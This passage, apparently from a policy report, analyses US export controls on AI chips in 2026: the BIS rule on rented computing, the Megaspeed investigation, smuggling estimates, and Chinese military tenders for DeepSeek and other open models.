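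BIS relies on this indirect link in its November 2026 rule, arguing that large amounts of rented computing can produce models "capable of supporting military- and intelligence-related activities", such as weapons design and cyber-espionage. Because this argument is about what a good model could do, whoever trained it, it applies to nearly all advanced AI work by Chinese companies and doesn't depend on any evidence that the PLA is renting chips in Malaysia.

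### The AI Diffusion Rule and the disputed gap

In January 2025, BIS under the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips, with different terms for different groups of countries. The system would have covered a reseller in Malaysia even if nobody suspected it of having a Chinese customer. The rule would also have controlled the weights of some AI models.

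The diffusion rule formally took effect on publication, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave companies 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Technology companies and allied governments protested. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but had not decided what the replacement would be. BIS never enforced the rule, though it remained in the regulations for another eighteen months.

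The diffusion rule rewrote the licence requirements and made them worldwide. If BIS was not enforcing the new version, it was unclear whether the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries was still in force. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty after May 2025 about which parts of the diffusion rule still applied, including parts that repeated earlier BIS guidance.

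On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that a licence was required to sell advanced chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an "18-month enforcement gap" before this, although the diffusion rule had been published less than 17 months earlier and withdrawn only about a year earlier. Trump administration officials disputed that there was any gap.

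The officials have some support in the rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Its January 2026 rule on the H200 kept the presumption of denial for sales to Chinese companies' operations outside China, which would have made little sense if BIS thought such sales needed no licence. But BIS would hardly have needed to issue a clarification if every exporter had read the law as requiring one. Tech Times writes that Chinese firms "may have" bought Blackwell chips during the gap, which is not evidence that any did.

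The question may have mattered less than it seems for the largest users, because a Chinese company could rent Blackwell chips abroad from a data centre with no Chinese parent.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a cloud-computing company based in Singapore, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. Its former head, the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang, reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, that would buy 400,000 chips, or considerably fewer if the sum includes complete servers.

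Renting these chips to Chinese customers was generally lawful until November 2026, but US authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting some of the chips themselves to China.

The Commerce and Justice departments published a timeline of their Megaspeed investigation on 16 November 2026, which ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, summarises. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025 Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) confirms that the investigation is criminal.

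Singapore has looked into possible false declarations about servers shipped through the country to Malaysia. Its police found no offence but gave Alice Huang a warning and barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), and investigations there continue. In Malaysia, the trade ministry and customs are checking whether Megaspeed's local unit, SpeedMatrix, sent any of its chips to other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026).

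Megaspeed denies the allegations and says it takes its obligations under US law extremely seriously. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the company has also announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs. An audit could largely settle whether chips were diverted, because investigators could compare the serial numbers of the chips in the racks with Nvidia's sales records. It would be more convincing if an outsider did the counting. It would not show what Megaspeed's customers had used the chips for.

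Johnson calls Megaspeed a Chinese company, while most accounts call it Singaporean. The difference matters because Nvidia would have needed a licence to sell restricted chips to a company whose ultimate parent was in China, even if every chip had stayed in Malaysia.

So far, the public record shows a long investigation and a supplier that stopped selling. It does not establish that Megaspeed sent chips to China, and the allegations are about China in general, not the PLA.

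The case became a political issue in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Nvidia had made its own decision about seventeen months earlier, so the delay probably made little difference to its direct sales. But the delay does suggest that BIS's enforcement depends on trade diplomacy as well as its investigators' findings.

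### How many chips are smuggled

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can observe the whole trade. Researchers have to work from press reports, court cases and sellers' claims, then estimate how much smuggling goes undetected.

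Known cases are much smaller. In August 2025 US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in Los Angeles with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips through their company, ALX Solutions. At $30,000 a chip, that would be between several hundred and about 3,000 chips. The House committee says the company sent at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia, and that companies in Hong Kong and mainland China paid for them instead of the stated users. Singapore's police arrested nine people and charged three in February 2025. More recently, a Chinese national was charged over 917 smuggled servers, which would hold 7,336 chips if each had eight.

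We cannot tell from these cases whether the median estimate is right. If it is, investigators have publicly accounted for only a small part of the trade.

A single lawful rental can provide computing power on a scale similar to smuggling. ByteDance reportedly arranged to use 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, which have about as much processing performance as 82,000 H100s. That is more than half the performance of the 140,000 smuggled chips, even if all of those were H100s. A crackdown on smuggling would not have affected that deal.

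BIS has few people to look for smugglers. Grunewald and Fist reported in 2025 that it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The House committee concluded that weak enforcement and limited penalties "fail to deter violations". Investigations of known suspects can also be slow. Commerce opened the Megaspeed case in 2024, and the Justice Department was still investigating in November 2026.

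BIS therefore relies heavily on other governments. The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026) reports that Malaysian police have spent more than a year and a half investigating whether smugglers used the country as a transit hub or worked through local proxy companies.

### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule (RIN 0694-AK50), which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. This is unusual for an export-control rule and fits Bessent's complaint about the Commerce Department.

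The most important provision concerns rented computing. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing to certain customers. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS reviews the applications case by case.

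The new restrictions apply wherever a data centre is located, but they are aimed at data centres outside embargoed countries that serve customers from those countries. Johnson instead describes the restrictions as applying to data centres in the embargoed countries.

BIS still controls the chip rather than treating computing time as an export, but the need for a licence depends on how the data centre uses the chip. The rule can therefore also apply to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts renting a significant volume of computing to Chinese customers, its owner or operator must then get a licence. Data centres that were already doing so when BIS published the rule have 90 days to get one or "face future export restrictions".

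Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance of 12 million, at one data centre or at several that are linked and work as a unit. For two of the chips discussed earlier, that makes:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s or H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

Aolani's reported 36,000 B200s are about 108 times the limit. Training the 70-billion-weight model on 760 H100s would take about eight months, so the threshold still allows serious work, though not enough to compete with the leading laboratories.

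The rule is designed to stop Chinese companies from training leading models on rented American chips, rather than to find small military customers. Its threshold is far above most of the military requests in public records. The PLA laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s in 2025 was asking for about 2 percent of the threshold. A foreign data centre whose Chinese customers together used only sixteen H100s would not need a licence under this provision, though older controls on weapons work might still apply.

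#### Due diligence and an exemption

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in Macau or the embargoed countries owns or controls those customers, even through other companies. As under the suspended Affiliates Rule, searching for a customer's name is not enough. For example, a data centre in Johor would have to find out who ultimately owns a Singapore start-up that wants to rent a thousand GPUs.

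BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it thinks they don't pose the same threat. But a company can use the same chips to run a recommender system and later to train a language model, and ByteDance does both kinds of work. The data centre may have to trust what the customer says about how the customer is using the chips, and the military end-user rule had the same weakness in 2020.

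#### The five added countries

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says present a higher than normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence if the transactions meet certain reporting conditions.

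If a Malaysian company orders 2,000 H200s for a data centre in Johor, the seller needs a licence even if all the customers will be Malaysian. If an American company places the same order, the destination does not trigger a licence requirement. But if the American company plans to use 1,000 of the chips for a Chinese internet company's language models, those chips have a combined score of 15.8 million, which is over the threshold, so the seller needs a licence if it knows about the plan. If only 500 chips are for the Chinese customer, the score is 7.9 million and the rental provision does not apply.

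BIS also warns that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower standing in the export-control system.

#### Chip factories

Another part of the rule concerns Chinese companies that design chips and have them made abroad. The House committee says that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million pieces of silicon for a Chinese design firm, Sophgo, which passed them on to Huawei for its AI processors. Since January 2025, chip factories have had to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The November rule allows fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer or its parent company is in certain countries.

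#### When the rule took effect

BIS dated its press release on the rule 15 November, and the rule became public on the 16th. The Associated Press reported that it "took effect immediately", but under the rule's text, it took effect when it was published in the Federal Register on 19 November. The 90-day period for existing data-centre services therefore ends on 17 February 2027. Johnson applies the 90 days to pending chip sales, but Morrison Foerster describes a separate 30-day allowance for qualifying shipments already in transit. Comments on the rule are due by 19 January 2027.

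The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule and restores the earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, which should end the dispute over which of those requirements still applied.

### Objections from industry and host countries

The law firm Morrison Foerster has questioned how the rule treats earlier data-centre deals, calling some of BIS's statements about their legal status "contestable". BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that it did not regulate rented computing, and companies invested billions of dollars on that understanding. The firm also expects arguments over the threshold and over when data centres count as linked.

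Congress may strengthen BIS's legal authority. The Remote Access Security Act, which the Republican congressman Michael Lawler introduced in 2025 and the House has passed, would let BIS restrict access to chips through the cloud as it restricts exports. The House committee also wanted limits on cloud providers inside the United States. The new rule's provisions on overseas data centres do not include such limits, and renting out a chip that stays in the United States does not count as exporting it, whoever the customer is.

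Malaysia has the most at stake of the five countries. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the country has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, and that analysts warn closer scrutiny could slow the industry's growth. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators to comply and said the government would inform all 117 approved projects once the requirements were clear. He was less willing to accept the American account of smuggling, saying "We cannot simply accuse" and that his government had received no evidence that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips.

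The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls for more guidance and support for companies dealing with the licences. The exemption for American-owned companies gives them an advantage over local competitors, who must wait for a licence to buy the same chips for the same town.

Malaysia is considering a law that would let it monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). The law could help BIS more than another American rule, because Malaysian officials can enter a data centre in Johor without the permission American officials need.

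On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia could accept American conditions on what American companies make there, but would not agree to stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing and producing chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His position may not conflict directly with the November rule, because he was talking about chips made in Malaysia and the rule mainly affects chips that data centres import. The two still conflict in spirit, since BIS wants Malaysian companies to treat Chinese customers differently from others.

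China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally on remote access, as EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported. The rule took effect on 19 November.

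## DeepSeek's models in Chinese military tenders

Once a commercial laboratory publishes a language model's weights, the PLA can benefit from the American chips used to train it without buying or renting any. The best-documented case is DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company that released its R1 model in January 2025. By March, a military unit in Anhui province was asking bidders for a cyber training system that could work with DeepSeek's models.

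### From a training cluster to a military server

DeepSeek's V4 models, which the company previewed in April 2026, give an idea of how many chips it takes to train such a model and then to run it. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb for training, that took:

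6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

Training the model would take ten thousand H100s about four weeks. To run it, a computer must hold all 1.6 trillion weights in memory. DeepSeek stores most of them in four bits (half a byte) each, so they take up a little over 800 gigabytes. They fit on a single server with eight H200s, which has 1,128 gigabytes of memory. The smaller V4-Flash has 284 billion weights and would fit on two H200s.

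A contractor that wants to equip a military headquarters with V4 therefore needs one server. It downloads the free weights and connects the model to the unit's reports, maps or sensor data. It may also train the model a little further on military documents. Then it installs the system on a network with no link to the internet. The contractor can do all of this without DeepSeek knowing.

### Which chips DeepSeek trained on

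CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* explains that DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, an investment firm that had built up computing equipment and staff for AI-driven trading. High-Flyer bought about 10,000 Nvidia GPUs in 2021, before the United States restricted them.

The evidence about which chips DeepSeek used is best for V3, the model on which it based R1. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until October 2023. Investigators have looked into whether DeepSeek also got restricted chips through intermediaries in Singapore.

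The claims that DeepSeek trained models on banned chips rest on anonymous sources. The Decoder relayed a report that DeepSeek was using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for training, and Nvidia replied that it had no evidence of the hidden data centres the report described. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, which BIS bars exporters from sending to China. The official thought the chips were in Inner Mongolia but would not say how the government knew, or how DeepSeek had obtained them. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American hardware from the model, which would make the allegation hard to test. According to Arab News, which carried the report, DeepSeek did not respond. The Chinese embassy objected to "overstretching the concept of national security", but in the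 remarks Reuters quoted it neither confirmed nor denied the claim about the chips.

The next major model was V4, and accounts of its training conflict. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips, and Tom's Hardware wrote that V4 had avoided Nvidia's hardware entirely. Huawei said only that its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which relays Reuters. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. Its technical report mentions both companies' chips only to say that DeepSeek had verified one technique for splitting up the work on each, as EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) notes.

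Flash also took less computing to train than the other model. It used 13 billion weights per token and trained on 32 trillion tokens, which works out to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Even if Huawei's chips had done all of that, they would have supplied only a fifth of the training computing for the two models. Nvidia chips probably did most of the rest, since the South China Morning Post reported around the same time that leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training.

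Whatever the truth about Blackwell, DeepSeek's lawful chips were enough to produce the models that the PLA started asking for in 2025.

### What the PLA asked for

McFaul and Bresnick found PLA requests for models from several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, pick out key information, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another buyer wanted DeepSeek in a system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. The Anhui unit was buying a cyber range, a closed network where staff practise attack and defence, and its requirements included "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The PLA also requested a DeepSeek model to use with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

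Two House committees described more of these notices in November 2026. The table is based on IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). Qwen is Alibaba's family of models, Kimi is Moonshot's and GLM is Zhipu's.

| Date of notice | What the military wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models that staff could adapt on an office network | GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for developing a command information system | DeepSeek, Qwen |
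| May 2026 | Software and AI agents on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| July 2026 | Help with writing and checking medical records | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| July 2026 | A cyber range | DeepSeek |

The first of these tenders predates R1 by three months, so DeepSeek's success did not create the PLA's interest in commercial language models. The July tender for a cyber range has the same two requirements as the Anhui one from sixteen months earlier. It could be for a second facility, or the same unit could be trying again, in which case a count of tenders would count one purchase twice.

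Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that involved DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). By 2026 some buyers were listing several model families together, which suggests they regard the models as interchangeable.

The same investigation covered patents, research papers and company announcements. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that uses DeepSeek and can drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour on combat-support tasks. Beihang University applied for a patent on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to deal with small, low-flying targets such as other drones. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take human planners 48 hours.

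Reuters could not verify the Xi'an result, which is hard to interpret. The system would have had to assess about 208 scenarios a second. If the model had written just 100 tokens on each, that would be nearly 21,000 tokens a second, about 150 times what DeepSeek's own service was delivering to a single user in December 2026. A large cluster could reach that rate by running many copies of the model in parallel. But it seems more likely that an ordinary simulation program did most of the computation and the language model set up the scenarios or summarised the results.

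### What officials and companies said

A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly" helped China's armed forces and intelligence services and would probably continue to do so. The tenders alone do not show that DeepSeek helped willingly, because a contractor can use its published models without the company's help or consent. The department may have other evidence. DeepSeek, Norinco and China's defence ministry did not reply to Reuters.

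In January 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick that Nvidia had given DeepSeek "extensive technical support" and that DeepSeek was now part of PLA systems (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). If he is right, Nvidia's engineers helped the PLA by helping an ordinary commercial customer. Nvidia had told Reuters a few months earlier that China "has more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications".

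There is more evidence of direct contact with the military for Zhipu than for DeepSeek. The two House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence bureau had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

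### Contractors and Huawei's chips

Private companies have won most of the PLA's contracts for DeepSeek-based tools, according to *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation by Cheung and Lau (2025). They found dozens of purchasing documents over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. This is a small number for a portal that carries around 25,000 notices a day by their account, though most of those are unrelated to AI.

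One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a private company from a coal-mining region. The company is also eligible for classified work. It advertises "domestically produced core components" and builds its systems mainly on Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips. Military and aerospace buyers have awarded it AI hardware contracts worth tens of millions of yuan.

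Suppliers to the PLA have good reason to stress their Chinese parts, so their advertisements may not reflect all the hardware they use. Sunny Cheung told Reuters that more contractors were claiming in 2025 to use only domestic hardware, but Reuters could not confirm this. Reuters did find military-linked research that used Huawei chips. The defence university and the Seven Sons filed 15 AI patent applications that cited Huawei's Ascend hardware, in the same period as the 35 that cited Nvidia's A100. Huawei declined to comment on military use.

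During 2026 DeepSeek made its models much easier to run on Huawei's chips. On 30 September it released programming tools for Ascend, developed with Huawei (AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026)). At the start of December it published the code it uses to serve a newer model, V4.1 Flash, to its own customers on Ascend 950 chips. In a two-hour sample, the system typically began answering after 277 milliseconds and then produced about 138 tokens a second for each user, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Most of the input was already stored in memory from earlier requests, so a military user submitting new documents should expect longer waits.

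The licence on that code lets anyone use it, and it also works on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both the model and well-tested software for running it on Huawei hardware are now free, so a contractor such as 100 Trust does not have to solve the engineering problems itself.

Huawei's chips can also be used to adapt a large model to a new purpose. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* reports that a group including Huawei retrained all of V4-Pro's weights on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Post-training refines a model after the far longer initial training, and a military institute would use a similar process to specialise a public model. Initial training is harder to move to Huawei's chips. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with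 training. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028, and say the companies are partners partly because DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

### Why end-user controls miss this route

End-user controls depend on a sale to a particular customer. A contractor can download V4 without a sale or an exporter, and DeepSeek, as a Chinese company, does not need an American licence to publish it. If BIS added every PLA unit in these tenders to the Entity List, the model would be no harder to download.

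Adding the laboratory to the Entity List would not help much either. Zhipu is on the list, but its newest open-weight model is the most capable at cyber tasks that the US standards institute NIST has identified, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's joint report with the China committee (2026). A listing does not affect models that a laboratory has already published.

The conditions on Nvidia's H200 have the same weakness. If an approved Chinese internet company uses its H200s to train a model for its shopping app and then publishes the weights, the PLA can use that model without access to the company's computers. The company can therefore screen all its cloud customers and still supply the military. Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department to close this gap, even if doing so "effectively prevents H200 exports to the PRC altogether". *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) found that most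 Chinese laboratories publish their weights, so closing the gap probably would have that effect. BIS could in theory make each buyer promise to keep its models private, but it could not check whether a buyer had secretly given one to the armed forces.

The remaining option is to limit the laboratories' own access to chips, through either the country-wide rule or the November 2026 rule on rented computing. Such limits can affect future models, but they cannot remove the copies of R1 and V4 that people already have.

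### Learning from American models

Chinese developers can save computing power through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger model. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on a huge scale, in a joint advisory. The House committees say major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to do it. Moonshot has denied building its Kimi K3 model this way, and the Chinese government says American companies do similar things.

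Military researchers distil American models themselves. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a review of more than 80 papers and patents by Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation. A PLA intelligence and cyberwarfare unit in Beijing used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that runs entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close ties to the arms industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a program that monitors social media. Anthropic says it does not offer Claude commercially in China. Both American models were small or old by 2026, so these projects provide little evidence about access to the best ones, but they needed hardly any chips.

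### Would slower laboratories mean a slower PLA?

McFaul and Bresnick argue that U.S. restrictions on American-designed chips would leave the PLA with weaker AI models. As far as they know, China's best models come from commercial laboratories, not the government, and the tenders show the PLA adopting those models. Many of these laboratories trained their models on American-designed chips, so restricting the chips would slow their progress.

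One reply is that the PLA could use open models from other countries. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences had already adapted an early version of Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, into an intelligence tool called ChatBIT, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. The version they used had 13 billion weights and could run on a single good GPU.

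But foreign models are a poor substitute for now. The House committees complain that the United States has no open-weight model that competes with Chinese ones on both price and performance. The PLA also wants what Chinese writers call "algorithmic sovereignty", or less dependence on Western technology, and every model family in the tenders the House committees cite is Chinese. Chip restrictions would therefore set the PLA back, at most by the difference between the Chinese models it would have had and the best models it could get instead.

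Sceptics also point out that a tender is not evidence of a working weapon. McFaul and Bresnick accept that their documents do not support broad claims about what the PLA has adopted. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek, and Cheung and Lau call its adoption "nascent".

Chinese military researchers also have doubts about DeepSeek's models. Cheung and Lau cite specialists at an army artillery academy who found R1 too big for small drones and other field equipment. They preferred V3, which they considered more compact, but it sometimes gave unstable or overly aggressive advice, such as assigning too many targets. The full versions of both models have 671 billion weights, so the specialists may have tested cut-down copies. Other institutes complained of unpredictable delays, results they could not reproduce on a poor network, and tests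 too small to prove much. More chips would help with the delays but would do less to make commanders trust the model's choice of targets.

The military effect of slowing a Chinese laboratory also depends on how its models are used. DeepSeek estimated in April 2026 that V4-Pro's reasoning was three to six months behind the best American models. A few more months would matter little to a unit that takes two years to test a translation system. Cyber units have more to gain from each new release, because they can try a model on real software as soon as they download it. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's latest model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, about as well as an American model whose developer had considered it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu reportedly trains on Huawei chips, so American chip restrictions may affect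 it less than they affect DeepSeek.

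## Whether chip restrictions slow Chinese military AI

Chip restrictions can slow Chinese military AI only through a series of steps. China obtains fewer advanced chips, which makes computing there more expensive or delays it. Chinese laboratories then train weaker models, and the PLA fields weaker forces than it otherwise would. Any of these steps can fail. A laboratory with fewer chips may write more efficient software, and a better model doesn't help a unit whose commander won't use it. Supporters and critics of the controls often treat evidence about chips as if it settled how the controls affect the PLA's forces.

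### The evidence for each outcome

There is good evidence that China has fewer advanced chips than it would like. Nvidia sold no H20s there in the quarter it reported in August 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Smuggling made up for some of the loss. The Wire China reports that the Center for a New American Security's estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024 would represent up to 40 percent of the computing used to train AI models. If smugglers supplied that much, the controls failed to stop many chips, but Chinese developers must also have had few others to train on. Beijing caused part of the shortage in 2026 by holding back H200s that BIS had licensed. Nobody outside China knows how many chips the PLA has.

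The PLA's failed tenders are the most direct evidence of delay. For cost, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, provides a useful comparison. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's best chip of 2026, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. Dividing each chip's speed at 4-bit arithmetic by its price gives:

B300: 13,500 trillion ÷ 40,000 ≈ 0.34 trillion operations a second per dollar

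950DT: 2,000 trillion ÷ 20,000 = 0.10 trillion operations a second per dollar

A buyer who can get only Huawei's chip therefore pays about 3.4 times as much for the same arithmetic. But both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips provide about 0.2 GB/s of memory bandwidth per dollar, and bandwidth usually limits speed more than arithmetic does when a finished model serves few users. If Epoch's guess at Huawei's price is right, losing access to Nvidia's chip makes training much more expensive but hardly changes the cost of running a model for few users.

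DeepSeek is the clearest example of a shortage holding back a model. According to Epoch, when the company tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help but still could not complete a training run, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia hardware. In January 2026, Chinese technology leaders were playing down hopes of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). Executives who want more chips have a reason to emphasize shortages, but they also have a reason to minimize them to reassure investors.

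Chinese models are closer to American ones than the difference in chips would suggest. The computing used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year. If nothing else differed, a laboratory with a tenth of its rivals' computing would be about 20 months behind:

log 10 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.7 years

DeepSeek said V4-Pro's reasoning was only three to six months behind the best American models. The gap may be this small because DeepSeek's engineers are unusually efficient, because the company has more chips than outsiders think, or because it copied American models. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee concluded in November 2026 that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If they are right, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) is hiding part of the damage that chip restrictions do.

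No public evidence shows whether the restrictions have made any Chinese weapon or unit less capable. Probasco and colleagues had no information about how well the systems in the PLA's requests performed in tests or operations. The PLA has not fought a war with any of them.

### The China nobody can observe

To measure the effect of the controls, a researcher would have to compare today's PLA with the one that would exist if BIS had done nothing in October 2022. Comparing China before and after the rule does not work, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the rule came out. Demand for AI chips then rose around the world, and Chinese companies would have spent far more on them with or without the controls. No other country is similar enough to China to serve as a comparison.

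Outsiders cannot observe China's computing power very well. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses it unless sellers have to identify their customers. Analysts have to work from satellite pictures, company statements and estimates of factory output. They can use these to estimate roughly how much computing power China has, but not how much it would have had without the restrictions.

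Much of the disagreement is therefore about what China would have done without the controls. Supporters of the controls think it would have bought millions of Nvidia's latest chips and trained models as good as America's. Critics think it would have kept depending on Nvidia, put less effort into Huawei's chips and remained vulnerable to a cut-off in a crisis. Both are plausible, and China might also have bought the American chips while still building up Huawei.

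### The Commission's report and the Horinger data centre

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission concluded in its November 2026 annual report that the gap in compute "is substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*). The Commission found China behind in advanced chipmaking, memory, chipmaking tools and software. It judged chips including Huawei's Ascend and Cambricon's Siyuan series inferior to Nvidia's and AMD's, according to AsiaOne.

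The Commission's conclusion is about computing and does not establish that the PLA is weaker. "Largely" is also a judgement about what would have happened in China without the restrictions, which nobody can observe. American companies would probably have outspent Chinese ones on data centres anyway. The Commission also reported that Chinese firms were remotely using Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia, so a count of the chips inside China understates the computing power available to Chinese developers.

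Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of the size of the gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capacity from satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures. It gives the estimate in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with an H100's.

| Date | Estimated capacity (H100-equivalents) | Power for computing equipment |
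|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 19,000 | 42 megawatts |
| May 2026 | 41,000 | 87 megawatts |
| August 2026 | 81,000 | 170 megawatts |
| Early 2028 (projected) | 141,000 | 351 megawatts |

Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, cost an estimated $6.4 billion and runs on Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. Epoch estimates that it has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

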